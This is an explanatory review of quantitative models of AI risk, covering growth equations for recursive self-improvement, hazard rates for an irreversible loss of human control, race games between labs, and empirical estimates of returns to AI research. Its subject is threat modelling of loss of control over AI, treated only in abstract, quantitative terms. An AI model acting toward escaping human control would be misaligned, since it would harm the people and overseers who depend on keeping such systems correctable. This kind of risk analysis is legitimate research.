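# Economic, Game-Theoretic and Agent-Based Simulations of AI Risk: How Assumptions about Intelligence Growth Change the Outcome

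## What AI-risk simulations are and how they are put together

An AI-risk simulation is a mathematical model that starts from assumptions about how AI capability grows and computes how likely a catastrophe is. By changing the assumptions and rerunning the model, researchers can see what would raise or lower that likelihood. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, unless a paper defines it differently. No such event has happened, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood from past cases. They instead combine components, mostly borrowed from other fields: growth equations from economics, hazard rates from the study of environmental disasters, and race models from game theory.

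The results of these simulations depend a lot on assumptions about how much each gain in AI capability speeds up the next. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, so better systems can speed up the development of their successors. If that feedback is strong, years of progress may happen in months, and safety researchers and governments have only those months to react. Weaker feedback gives them longer, but the world also spends longer living with powerful systems that it may not fully control. It isn't obvious in advance which case is more dangerous.

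### The order of work

Most modellers work in roughly the same order. They pick an outcome, write an equation for the growth of capability, choose numbers for that equation, and link the resulting growth to a danger. If the question requires it, they add choices for an actor to make, and then rival actors. Finally, they test how much the outcome changes when the inputs change.

A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes nearly the whole sequence. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks whether a regulator can cap the monthly danger from a leading AI lab while also limiting how many months the cap delays the lab's progress. The outcome is the probability of catastrophe during a "takeoff period", which begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually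 all cognitive tasks. Even this first step involves a judgment, because Gan stops counting danger when the period ends, on the assumption that an AI still under control by then could help keep its successors under control.

The growth equation is a *production function*, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Gan's inputs are the computing power (compute) that the lab devotes to research and the quality of the AI doing it, and the output is the speed of progress. Speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Economists express such a relation as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. A square root gives an elasticity of 0.5, so 1 percent more compute makes research about half a percent faster.

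The feedback comes through the other input. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, the AI at the end of the takeoff period makes research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. Compute also grows eightfold over the 18 months, and because research speed scales with its square root, this contributes a factor of about 2.8. Multiplied together, the two factors make research about 28 times as fast as it was at the start. Most of that acceleration comes from the factor of ten, which Gan lists as an illustrative parameter, not a measurement.

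*Calibration* means choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces known data or somebody's stated judgments. Gan's equation has a constant that sets the overall pace, which Gan adjusts until the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. Other modellers calibrate to measurements, such as the estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by about two thirds each year. Both practices are called calibration, so the word alone doesn't show whether a model was fitted to data or to judgments.

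The modeller can then represent danger as a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year. The twelve months add up to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not happened in an earlier one.

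The same formula works backwards, and modellers use it that way to calibrate. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff period at 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. Spread evenly over 18 months, that would be a hazard of about 0.077 a month. Gan instead lets the hazard climb with capability, and because capability itself shoots up at the end, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. (The model also separates danger that accrues with time from danger that accrues with each new gain.)

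The lab in Gan's model chooses how to divide its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and a regulator can restrict the division or order a pause. The model represents the rival only as a deadline. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a competitor could have caught up by then. Two companion papers add actual opponents to the same framework. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between countries.

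The simplest test is to change one input and run the model again. Gan reruns the main comparisons with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, and all but one keep their direction. A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs the model thousands of times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges that the modeller has stated. If the hazard is 0.01 a month and the takeoff period is equally likely to be any length from 12 to 36 months, the runs give probabilities of catastrophe between 11 and 30 percent, with an average of about 21. This spread reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller put in, so somebody who thinks the period could last five years will get a different one.

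### Five families of model

Few models include every step. Where the modeller stops, and how many actors the model contains, decides what it can compute.

| Family | What it computes | Where the growth assumption enters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth models | The path of AI capability over time | It is the central equation |
| Hazard models | The probability of catastrophe along a given path | It sets how long the world spends at each level of capability |
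| Decision models | The best choice for a single actor, such as a regulator | It sets what a month of delay costs and how much safety it buys |
| Game models | The choices of rivals who respond to one another | It sets how large a lead extra speed can buy |
| Agent-based models | The joint result of many actors, each following its own rule | It sets how quickly one actor's advantage builds up |

A pure growth model may predict that AI capability will rise sharply, but it doesn't model danger, so it leaves open whether the rise is a reason to worry. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The answer depends on the total elasticity, E, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the level already reached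 rises by 1 percent, counting all feedback. If E is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, and if E is below 1, progress fades unless people keep adding inputs.

A hazard model converts the capability path into a probability of catastrophe. If the hazard stays at 0.01 a month and stronger feedback shortens the takeoff period from 36 months to 18, the probability of catastrophe drops from 30 percent to 16, because there is less time for things to go wrong. Few people who worry about AI would accept that as an argument for speed, and the usual reply is that the hazard depends on capability, on pace and on how much safety research has been done in the meantime. How a modeller specifies that dependence matters as much as the growth equation.

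In a decision model, someone chooses between options. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator who wants more compute for safety research and can take it from a lab's customers or from its capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety work more time but also delays the better services that customers would get from the finished system. The growth assumption determines how many months of delay each cut to capability research causes.

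Game models rely on the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In an example with invented numbers, two labs race for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 45. If only one lab hurries, it is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent. It can expect 70, and its careful rival gets nothing. If both hurry, they again have even chances of winning, but the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, so each can expect 25. Each lab does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. The equilibrium is therefore for both to hurry, although both would be better off if both were careful.

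Treating a win as certain for a lab that hurries alone makes an implicit assumption about growth. It fits a world in which a small lead compounds into an unbeatable one. Suppose instead that gains in AI do not compound like that, and hurrying alone raises the chance of winning to only 60 percent. The hurrying lab can then expect 42, less than the 45 it gets by staying careful. Its careful rival can expect 28, more than the 25 it would get by hurrying too. Both labs therefore stay careful, although the prize and the dangers have not changed.

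An agent-based model simulates individual actors following set rules, rather than solving for an equilibrium. For example, a model might contain 500 firms. Every month, each firm looks at a randomly chosen competitor and copies its safety policy if that competitor earned more. The modeller runs this for ten simulated years and counts how many firms are still careful. If early gains compound, a few reckless firms can pull ahead and the rest soon copy them, but careful firms may survive long enough to be imitated if gains fade. The approach suits situations where there are too many actors, or the actors have too little foresight, for game-theoretic analysis. Its drawback is that the result depends on behavioural rules, such as this copying rule, which the modeller has to make up or find evidence for.

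Most work that quantifies AI risk combines at least two of these families. Gan's papers, for example, join a growth equation to a hazard and then add a decision.

### From Good's argument to models of risk

The field began with a verbal argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Although the argument is partly a warning, Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

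Half a century later, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) expressed the argument in terms of growth theory. In one of its examples, a machine improves itself at a rate equal to its current intelligence raised to the power 1 + ω, so the total elasticity E is 1 + ω. If ω is above zero, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. If ω is below zero, percentage growth slows as intelligence rises. The explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on the size of ω. The paper also gives reasons why ω might be low, mainly that good ideas may run out. In its analogy, a smarter machine would be a better fisherman but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

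*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes the chips, research budgets and dates that the equation left out. The report, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Its model tracks spending, hardware and algorithms, and partly capable AI can speed up research well before full automation. Davidson's best guess was that training the AI that could automate everything would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as training the AI that could automate 20 percent. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website, built by that research organisation, where visitors can enter their own parameters and see how the result changes.

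Davidson's model estimates speeds and dates but not the probability of catastrophe. Economists had been weighing growth against existential risk in separate work for some years. Gan traces that work through the growth economist Charles Jones, who studied when AI progress should stop and how much to spend on making it safer in papers from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 papers combine the two lines of work. In Gan's models, AI that speeds up its own development also drives existential risk, and safety research competes for chips with serving customers and advancing AI.

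### Conditional results and forecasts

All of these models show what outcome would follow from a given set of inputs. Presenting that outcome as a forecast also means asserting that the inputs are correct.

The 75 percent probability of catastrophe in Gan's model is an input, though a reader who sees it in a summary could mistake it for a finding. Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project's example, writes that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates", and points to much lower figures elsewhere, such as surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The model calculates how policies change that probability. In the paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on, cuts the probability from 75 percent to 51 percent. Starting from 25 percent, the same policy cuts it to 14 percent. The final probability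 depends on the starting one, but the ranking of policies is less sensitive to it. In both cases, this policy comes within a percentage point of the best tested alternative that also slows research.

Some results about growth are also conditional. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13 percent of tasks across the economy could be enough to set off explosive growth, assuming that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest. They think such bottlenecks are important, and they call their result "a statement about possibility". Cunningham and colleagues separate the condition from the evidence, an approach other modellers could copy. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if one more point on a standard index of AI capability raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual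 figure, since AI coding agents came into use, is 9 percent and rising. They don't forecast when it will reach 15 percent.

To turn a model into a forecast, someone has to judge how likely each set of inputs is and how wrong the equations might be, and most of this happens outside the simulation. For example, in his summary of the work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson explains that he adjusted the results of a Monte Carlo analysis by hand to account for things the model leaves out, including sudden jumps in progress and delays in putting AI to use. He calls the resulting probabilities personal and "not robust", and expects that they will probably look unreasonable in hindsight.

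A conditional answer may be more useful to a decision-maker anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change it. The study calls for forecasters to ask how the outcome would change under different investments or diplomacy, which a simulation can explore. It also reports that the field has no set of resolved forecasts to check its methods against, so even a carefully built model has little track record.

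## Writing the growth equation: when AI progress speeds up or fades

Several recent models of AI progress start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones was studying economic growth and applied it to technology in general, but modellers of AI usually apply it to algorithmic efficiency. When this efficiency triples, reaching the same AI capability takes a third of the computing power.

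### The Jones model of research

The equation gives the amount by which efficiency rises each year:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of efficiency, Ȧ is its yearly gain, L is research effort (in the original model, the number of human researchers), and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Most of the disagreement is about the exponents λ and β.

λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

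β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a fifth. Growth fades unless somebody keeps adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that this has been the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

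The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. It is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort produces. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2, because doubling effort raises the growth rate just enough to offset the slowdown from two doublings of efficiency. Researchers disagree about whether r is above or below 1 for AI.

### When AI supplies the research effort

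Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles whenever A does. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the next idea is harder to find.

In the equation, this means replacing L with a constant times A, which gives

Ȧ = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

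The exponent is the total elasticity, E. Subtracting 1 and using r = λ/β gives

E − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1)

Since β is positive, E is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. There are three regimes:

- If r is below 1, growth fades. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, growth accelerates with no additional staff or chips, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

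Economists call the middle case a knife-edge, because it requires r to be exactly 1.

The value of r determines which regime applies, but the strength of the acceleration also depends on β. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, uses median values that give an r of 1.2 and an E of 1.05. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), by Li, Gao and colleagues, illustrates its mathematics with an r of about 1.39 and an E of 1.39. The two values of r are similar, but if both models started from the same growth rate, with efficiency tripling in a year, a thousandfold gain would take 5.3 years with the first set of values and 2.2 years with the second. The second set also has a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. If λ can't exceed 1, as many modellers assume, an r of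 1.39 gives an E of at most 1.28.

These models describe growth in efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because the amount of AI labour multiplies. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and the best strategy presumably combines gains in efficiency and intelligence. Modellers use efficiency partly because they can measure it, whereas there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

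### How long a thousandfold gain takes

To see how much E matters, take an efficiency that currently triples every year, which is roughly the measured rate for training language models. In continuous terms, the growth rate g is ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives the time needed to multiply efficiency by any factor X:

t = (1 − X^(1−E)) / ((E − 1) × g)

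When E is 1, the formula becomes t = ln X / g. The table gives results for three values of E, all with λ at 0.6.

| | E = 0.7 | E = 1 | E = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| r | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| First tenfold gain | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Second tenfold gain | 6.0 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Third tenfold gain | 12.0 years | 2.1 years | 0.4 years |
| Thousandfold gain in total | 21 years | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |
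| Efficiency becomes infinite | never | never | after 3.0 years |

The first tenfold gain takes between 1.5 and 3 years in all three cases, so an observer might have trouble telling them apart early on. The differences then compound. When E is 1.3, each tenfold gain takes half as long as the previous one, and when E is 0.7, it takes twice as long. In both of these cases, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months at the start. Once it has risen a thousandfold, it doubles every 29 days in the accelerating case and every 5 years in the fading one.

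These figures assume that growth starts at its present rate when AI takes over the research. Replacing a limited human workforce with a huge number of fast AI researchers would probably raise that rate straight away. Forethought assumes an initial speed-up of between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. This divides all the times in the table by the same factor. With an eightfold speed-up, a thousandfold gain at an E of 0.7 takes 2.6 years instead of 21, which is about as fast as the accelerating case without a speed-up. An E below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress could still be very fast for a few years while it fades.

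### The gap in Good's argument

The fading case is also a counterexample to Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that the argument implicitly repeats the design step, with each machine designing a better one.

Good's premises can all be true when E is 0.7. AI can do all the research, and each generation can design a more efficient successor, with no limit to how efficient successors can become. There is still no explosion, because each improvement takes longer than the last. An explosion requires the further premise that the extra research ability from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one, which in the Jones model means λ > β. If diminishing returns are steep enough, this premise is false even when machines can design better machines.

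Good was writing about machines that think better than people, so someone defending him could reply that the efficiency model leaves out the most important part. A smarter researcher may find things that any number of ordinary researchers would miss. This is a fair objection to relying on the efficiency model alone, and it gives a reason to think the true feedback is stronger than the model implies. How much stronger is an empirical question, so an intelligence explosion still can't be established by definition.

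### What the infinity means

At an E of 1.3, the equation reaches infinity after 1/((E − 1) × g) years, or about 3.0 years. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this will literally happen. The usual interpretation is that the equation must stop describing the world before that date, just as exponential growth stops describing bacteria in a dish when they run out of food.

The accelerating curve can be useful even if it eventually fails. If efficiency levels off only after rising by many orders of magnitude, the curve may fit for just a short period, but that period could cover a very large range of AI capability. For assessing risk, the thousandfold gain after 2.7 years matters more than the infinite value the equation reaches four and a half months later.

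One reason to dismiss the infinity is that feedback takes time. AI researchers have to train a new system and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*. In the example, the equation goes from a thousandfold gain to infinity in about 4.6 months. If training and deploying a new generation takes three months, only one generation can be completed in that time, and one generation can't produce an infinite gain.

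Ord proves a general version of this. When progress comes in rounds, each with a finite gain, efficiency can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. The rounds would have to shrink toward zero length quickly enough for their total to stay finite. In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year, so the total approaches four years. Real training runs and chip factories probably need some minimum amount of time, and any minimum, however short, prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time.

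Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it for research, and prove that efficiency then stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. But when r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. With a delay of three months and their r of 1.39, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In that time, efficiency would grow from a million times its original level to about a trillion times its original level.

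*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a growth rate that AI progress keeps raising while other inputs stay fixed. It mentions reaching infinity in finite time as another reasonable definition. In its equations, both definitions are met under the same condition. Once there is a delay, self-sustaining acceleration is still possible but reaching infinity in finite time is not, which seems like a good reason to prefer the first definition.

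### Why E is unlikely to stay constant

The calculations so far hold λ and β fixed while efficiency rises by many orders of magnitude. This assumption is convenient and may be close to the truth over a small range, but there are good reasons to doubt it over a large one.

Most obviously, efficiency has a ceiling, because matching a top human expert must take some minimum amount of computation. Forethought guesses that when AI first automates AI research completely, its efficiency will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below that ceiling. It estimates that human learning over a lifetime needs about 10^24 calculations, against perhaps 10^28 to train such an AI, so AI would have about 4 orders of magnitude to go (with a range of 2 to 6) before learning as efficiently as a person. It then adds another 4 to 10 for ways in which human learning itself falls short, such as how little data a brain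 takes in over a lifetime. Forethought acknowledges that much of this is guesswork.

In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, or a bit less than two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on. Forethought warns that this rule could be very wrong in either direction, since r might collapse early or hold steady until the last order of magnitude.

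A ceiling changes some results in the table much more than others. In the case with an E of 1.3, where r starts at 2, the same rule with a ceiling only 6 orders of magnitude away no longer produces infinite growth, but the thousandfold gain still comes after 3.1 years, compared with 2.7 without the ceiling. Growth peaks at that point, at 3.6 times its starting rate, and then slows. For the next few years, the starting value of r therefore matters a lot, while even a fairly low ceiling makes only a modest difference. The ceiling would matter more if r started nearer to 1, because a small drop in r would end the acceleration.

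Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, and they can find each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples that AI companies have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A constant β allows for ideas getting harder to find only at a steady rate, but a run of easy gains may simply end. AI that automates only part of the research would also use up some of the easy gains before full automation, leaving fewer for later systems.

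There's some evidence that AI agents doing research run out of easy gains faster than human researchers do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found easy improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small task, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that values of λ and β estimated from human research apply to AI.

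### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving some parts of an AI system and bad at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only temporarily.

Their example has two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching some capability takes 100 units of compute, 90 for a process AI can improve and 10 for one it can't. If AI cuts the first process's compute to a tenth, the total falls to 19 units, so overall efficiency rises about fivefold. Another tenfold cut only brings the total down to 10.9. However much AI improves the first process, overall efficiency can't rise more than tenfold, because the second process still needs 10 units.

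The feedback weakens well before that limit. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, then r is 3. If AI could improve everything, E would stay at 1.4 and progress would accelerate strongly. With the two processes, E starts at 1.27 and falls as the improvable process becomes a smaller share of the total cost. It drops below 1 once that share is under three quarters, which happens after overall efficiency has risen only 2.5-fold. Someone who measured E at the start would correctly find self-sustaining acceleration, but would be badly wrong to extrapolate it to a thousandfold gain.

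A spurt can also end because a single component has little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, researchers can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be far from their limits.

They expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes many. If that's right, the work that takes many resources to check will become the bottleneck. Progress could accelerate again if AI later becomes good at that work too, so it might come in spurts with slower periods between them.

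## Estimating the returns to AI research from data

Because progress can accelerate by itself only if r is above 1, several groups have tried to measure r. The simplest method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most of the central estimates are fairly close to 1, with ranges that extend well above and below it.

### Dividing two growth rates

The method follows from the Jones equation. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the push from growing effort exactly offsets the drag from ideas getting harder to find:

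λ × g_L = β × g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

Here g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_L is the growth rate of effort, both in continuous terms.

If growth isn't steady, the ratio can be far from r. Suppose r is 2 (with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3), and effort has long grown at 0.5 a year and efficiency at 1.0. AI companies then start hiring faster, so effort grows at 1.0 a year, but efficiency growth takes years to catch up. The ratio is 1 right after the change and only 1.7 three years later, although r is still 2. This could be happening in the real data, because the leading labs have expanded very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues think algorithmic progress has been smooth enough for the method to be a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect that to last if AI starts to speed up research substantially.

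The method also can't separate λ from β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show how serious this problem is in *Estimating Idea Production*, using 67 years of US productivity data. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that the data are worth only about 3 independent years for telling λ and β apart. The paper's best estimate of r for the whole economy is about 0.25, but the data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

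For AI, even a perfect measurement of r would therefore leave open how strong an acceleration would be, since that also depends on β.

### Estimates for software and AI

Some of the best data on software come from chess. The open-source chess engine Stockfish has a long series of versions whose playing strength is known. Erdil and colleagues convert gains in strength into equivalent reductions in the computing power needed, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. Because they have data for the whole series rather than just an average, they can fit the Jones equation directly and allow for random jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimate r at about 0.83.

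The data on AI itself are more limited. In computer vision, researchers know roughly how fast efficiency has grown on average, but don't have a good year-by-year series. Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian methods in such cases, starting from a wide range of plausible values and narrowing it using the data. Their central estimate of r for computer vision is about 1.4. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, draws on the same work for its default r of 1.25. It also lets β vary by about a factor of ten, which makes r vary by the same factor if λ is fixed.

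Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2025 and added an estimate for language models. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were very wide and extended below 1.

They then measured effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, because it took up roughly that share of research spending, makes effort grow at about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is about 0.96. If only staff counted, the same data would give an r of 1.3. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends on whether compute counts as research effort, which can't be determined from the growth rates.

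*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* changes the numerator instead. Most estimates of r use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. But the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a trained model needs to do its work. The paper's preferred estimate of growth in inference efficiency is 1.17 a year, based on the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Because that figure comes from a few models over a short period, the paper pools it with three training-based estimates and gets 0.92. Dividing the pooled figure by staff growth of 0.85 to 0.88 gives an r of 1.05 to 1.08, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 for the unpooled figure.

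### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Forethought's median r of 1.2 shows how much judgment can go into one of these numbers. It builds on an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate. It starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it five times:

1. More efficient training also makes it possible to train smarter models. Forethought treats this as equivalent to having more copies of the same model, which doubles r to 2.8.
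2. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example with fine-tuning and better prompting. This raises r to about 4.
3. Growing compute has let researchers run more experiments each year. In Forethought's scenario, compute stops growing, so r falls to about 3.
4. Larger hardware has also given researchers new easy gains to find at each new scale. With the hardware fixed, those run out, and r falls to about 1.7.
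5. Returns get worse as software approaches its limits. Allowing for this up to 2030 brings r down to 1.2.

All of these adjustments are reasonable, but several are larger than the gap between the final r and 1. In the first step, for example, Forethought multiplied by 2, while small machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0 and 2.5 would give about 1.5.

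Forethought acknowledges this uncertainty and gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with bounds a factor of three below and above the median. Under the distribution it uses, this range implies a probability of about 58 percent that r is above 1. Equally defensible bounds or adjustments would change that figure, so it is not a measured probability.

The first two adjustments also make Forethought's r include gains in capability as well as efficiency, so it measures something slightly different from the other estimates, including the 0.96 from OpenAI's data.

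### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues include capability in a more direct way. They split the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

- the returns to research, r
- the effect of efficiency on AI capability
- the effect of AI capability on research effort

If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

For the first link, they use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too. This gives an r of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The assumption about effort is based on rough figures. Each year, staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

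For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Across past models, a 1 percent increase in training compute goes with an increase of about 0.065 points on the index. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. Because they define capability as the exponential of the index, the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is about 6.5.

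They have almost no data for the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. They get 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. A single tripling of efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, the 7 points together roughly triple it. With an r of 1, tripled effort is just enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency at the same pace. If each point adds more than 15 percent, each tripling comes faster than the last.

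To compare this threshold with observed data, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By the end, Anthropic staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold.

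This is an average over the whole period, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by a third and the last eight tripled it. The total would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have added 14 to 15 percent, very close to the threshold. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the number of points that produced it may not be 16.

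### When the verdict reverses

The threshold depends on r, and r depends on two growth rates that nobody knows precisely. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold figure for efficiency growth, but it covers only pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Their table of evidence also includes much higher estimates. For the whole process of developing a model, it lists one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold.

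The first row below is the paper's calculation. The other rows are new calculations that keep the elasticity at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | r | Threshold per index point | Does 9 percent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | No |
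| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 10% | No, but barely |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would now be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion changes when efficiency growth reaches about sevenfold a year. Faster growth in effort raises the threshold, because it means that more research was needed to produce the same progress. In the tenfold case, effort growth of 3.7-fold a year, rather than threefold, would be enough to put the 9 percent below the threshold again.

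The 9 percent is probably too high to support the conclusion that AI progress may already be sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which over 16 points would be 2 to 4 percent a point, below the threshold in every row of the table. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people in that survey may have used weaker models than Anthropic's staff did.

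Self-reported speedups have a poor record of accuracy, and they measure how much faster people do their own tasks rather than how much faster research advances. Research also needs compute for experiments, so an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much research.

### Problems with measuring effort

Every estimate of r needs a measure of research effort, and all the measures have flaws. Counting papers leaves out most of the work that companies keep private. Counting a company's employees includes people who do no research. Spending on its own is also flawed, because hiring twice as many researchers may raise salaries or bring in less productive people.

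Ideas also spread between laboratories and between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which language models use but which drew heavily on computer vision. OpenAI's staff count includes none of the people who worked on them. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in the leading companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth rate and raise the estimate of r. But ideas from outside the big labs may contribute little if they don't work at the scale of the largest models.

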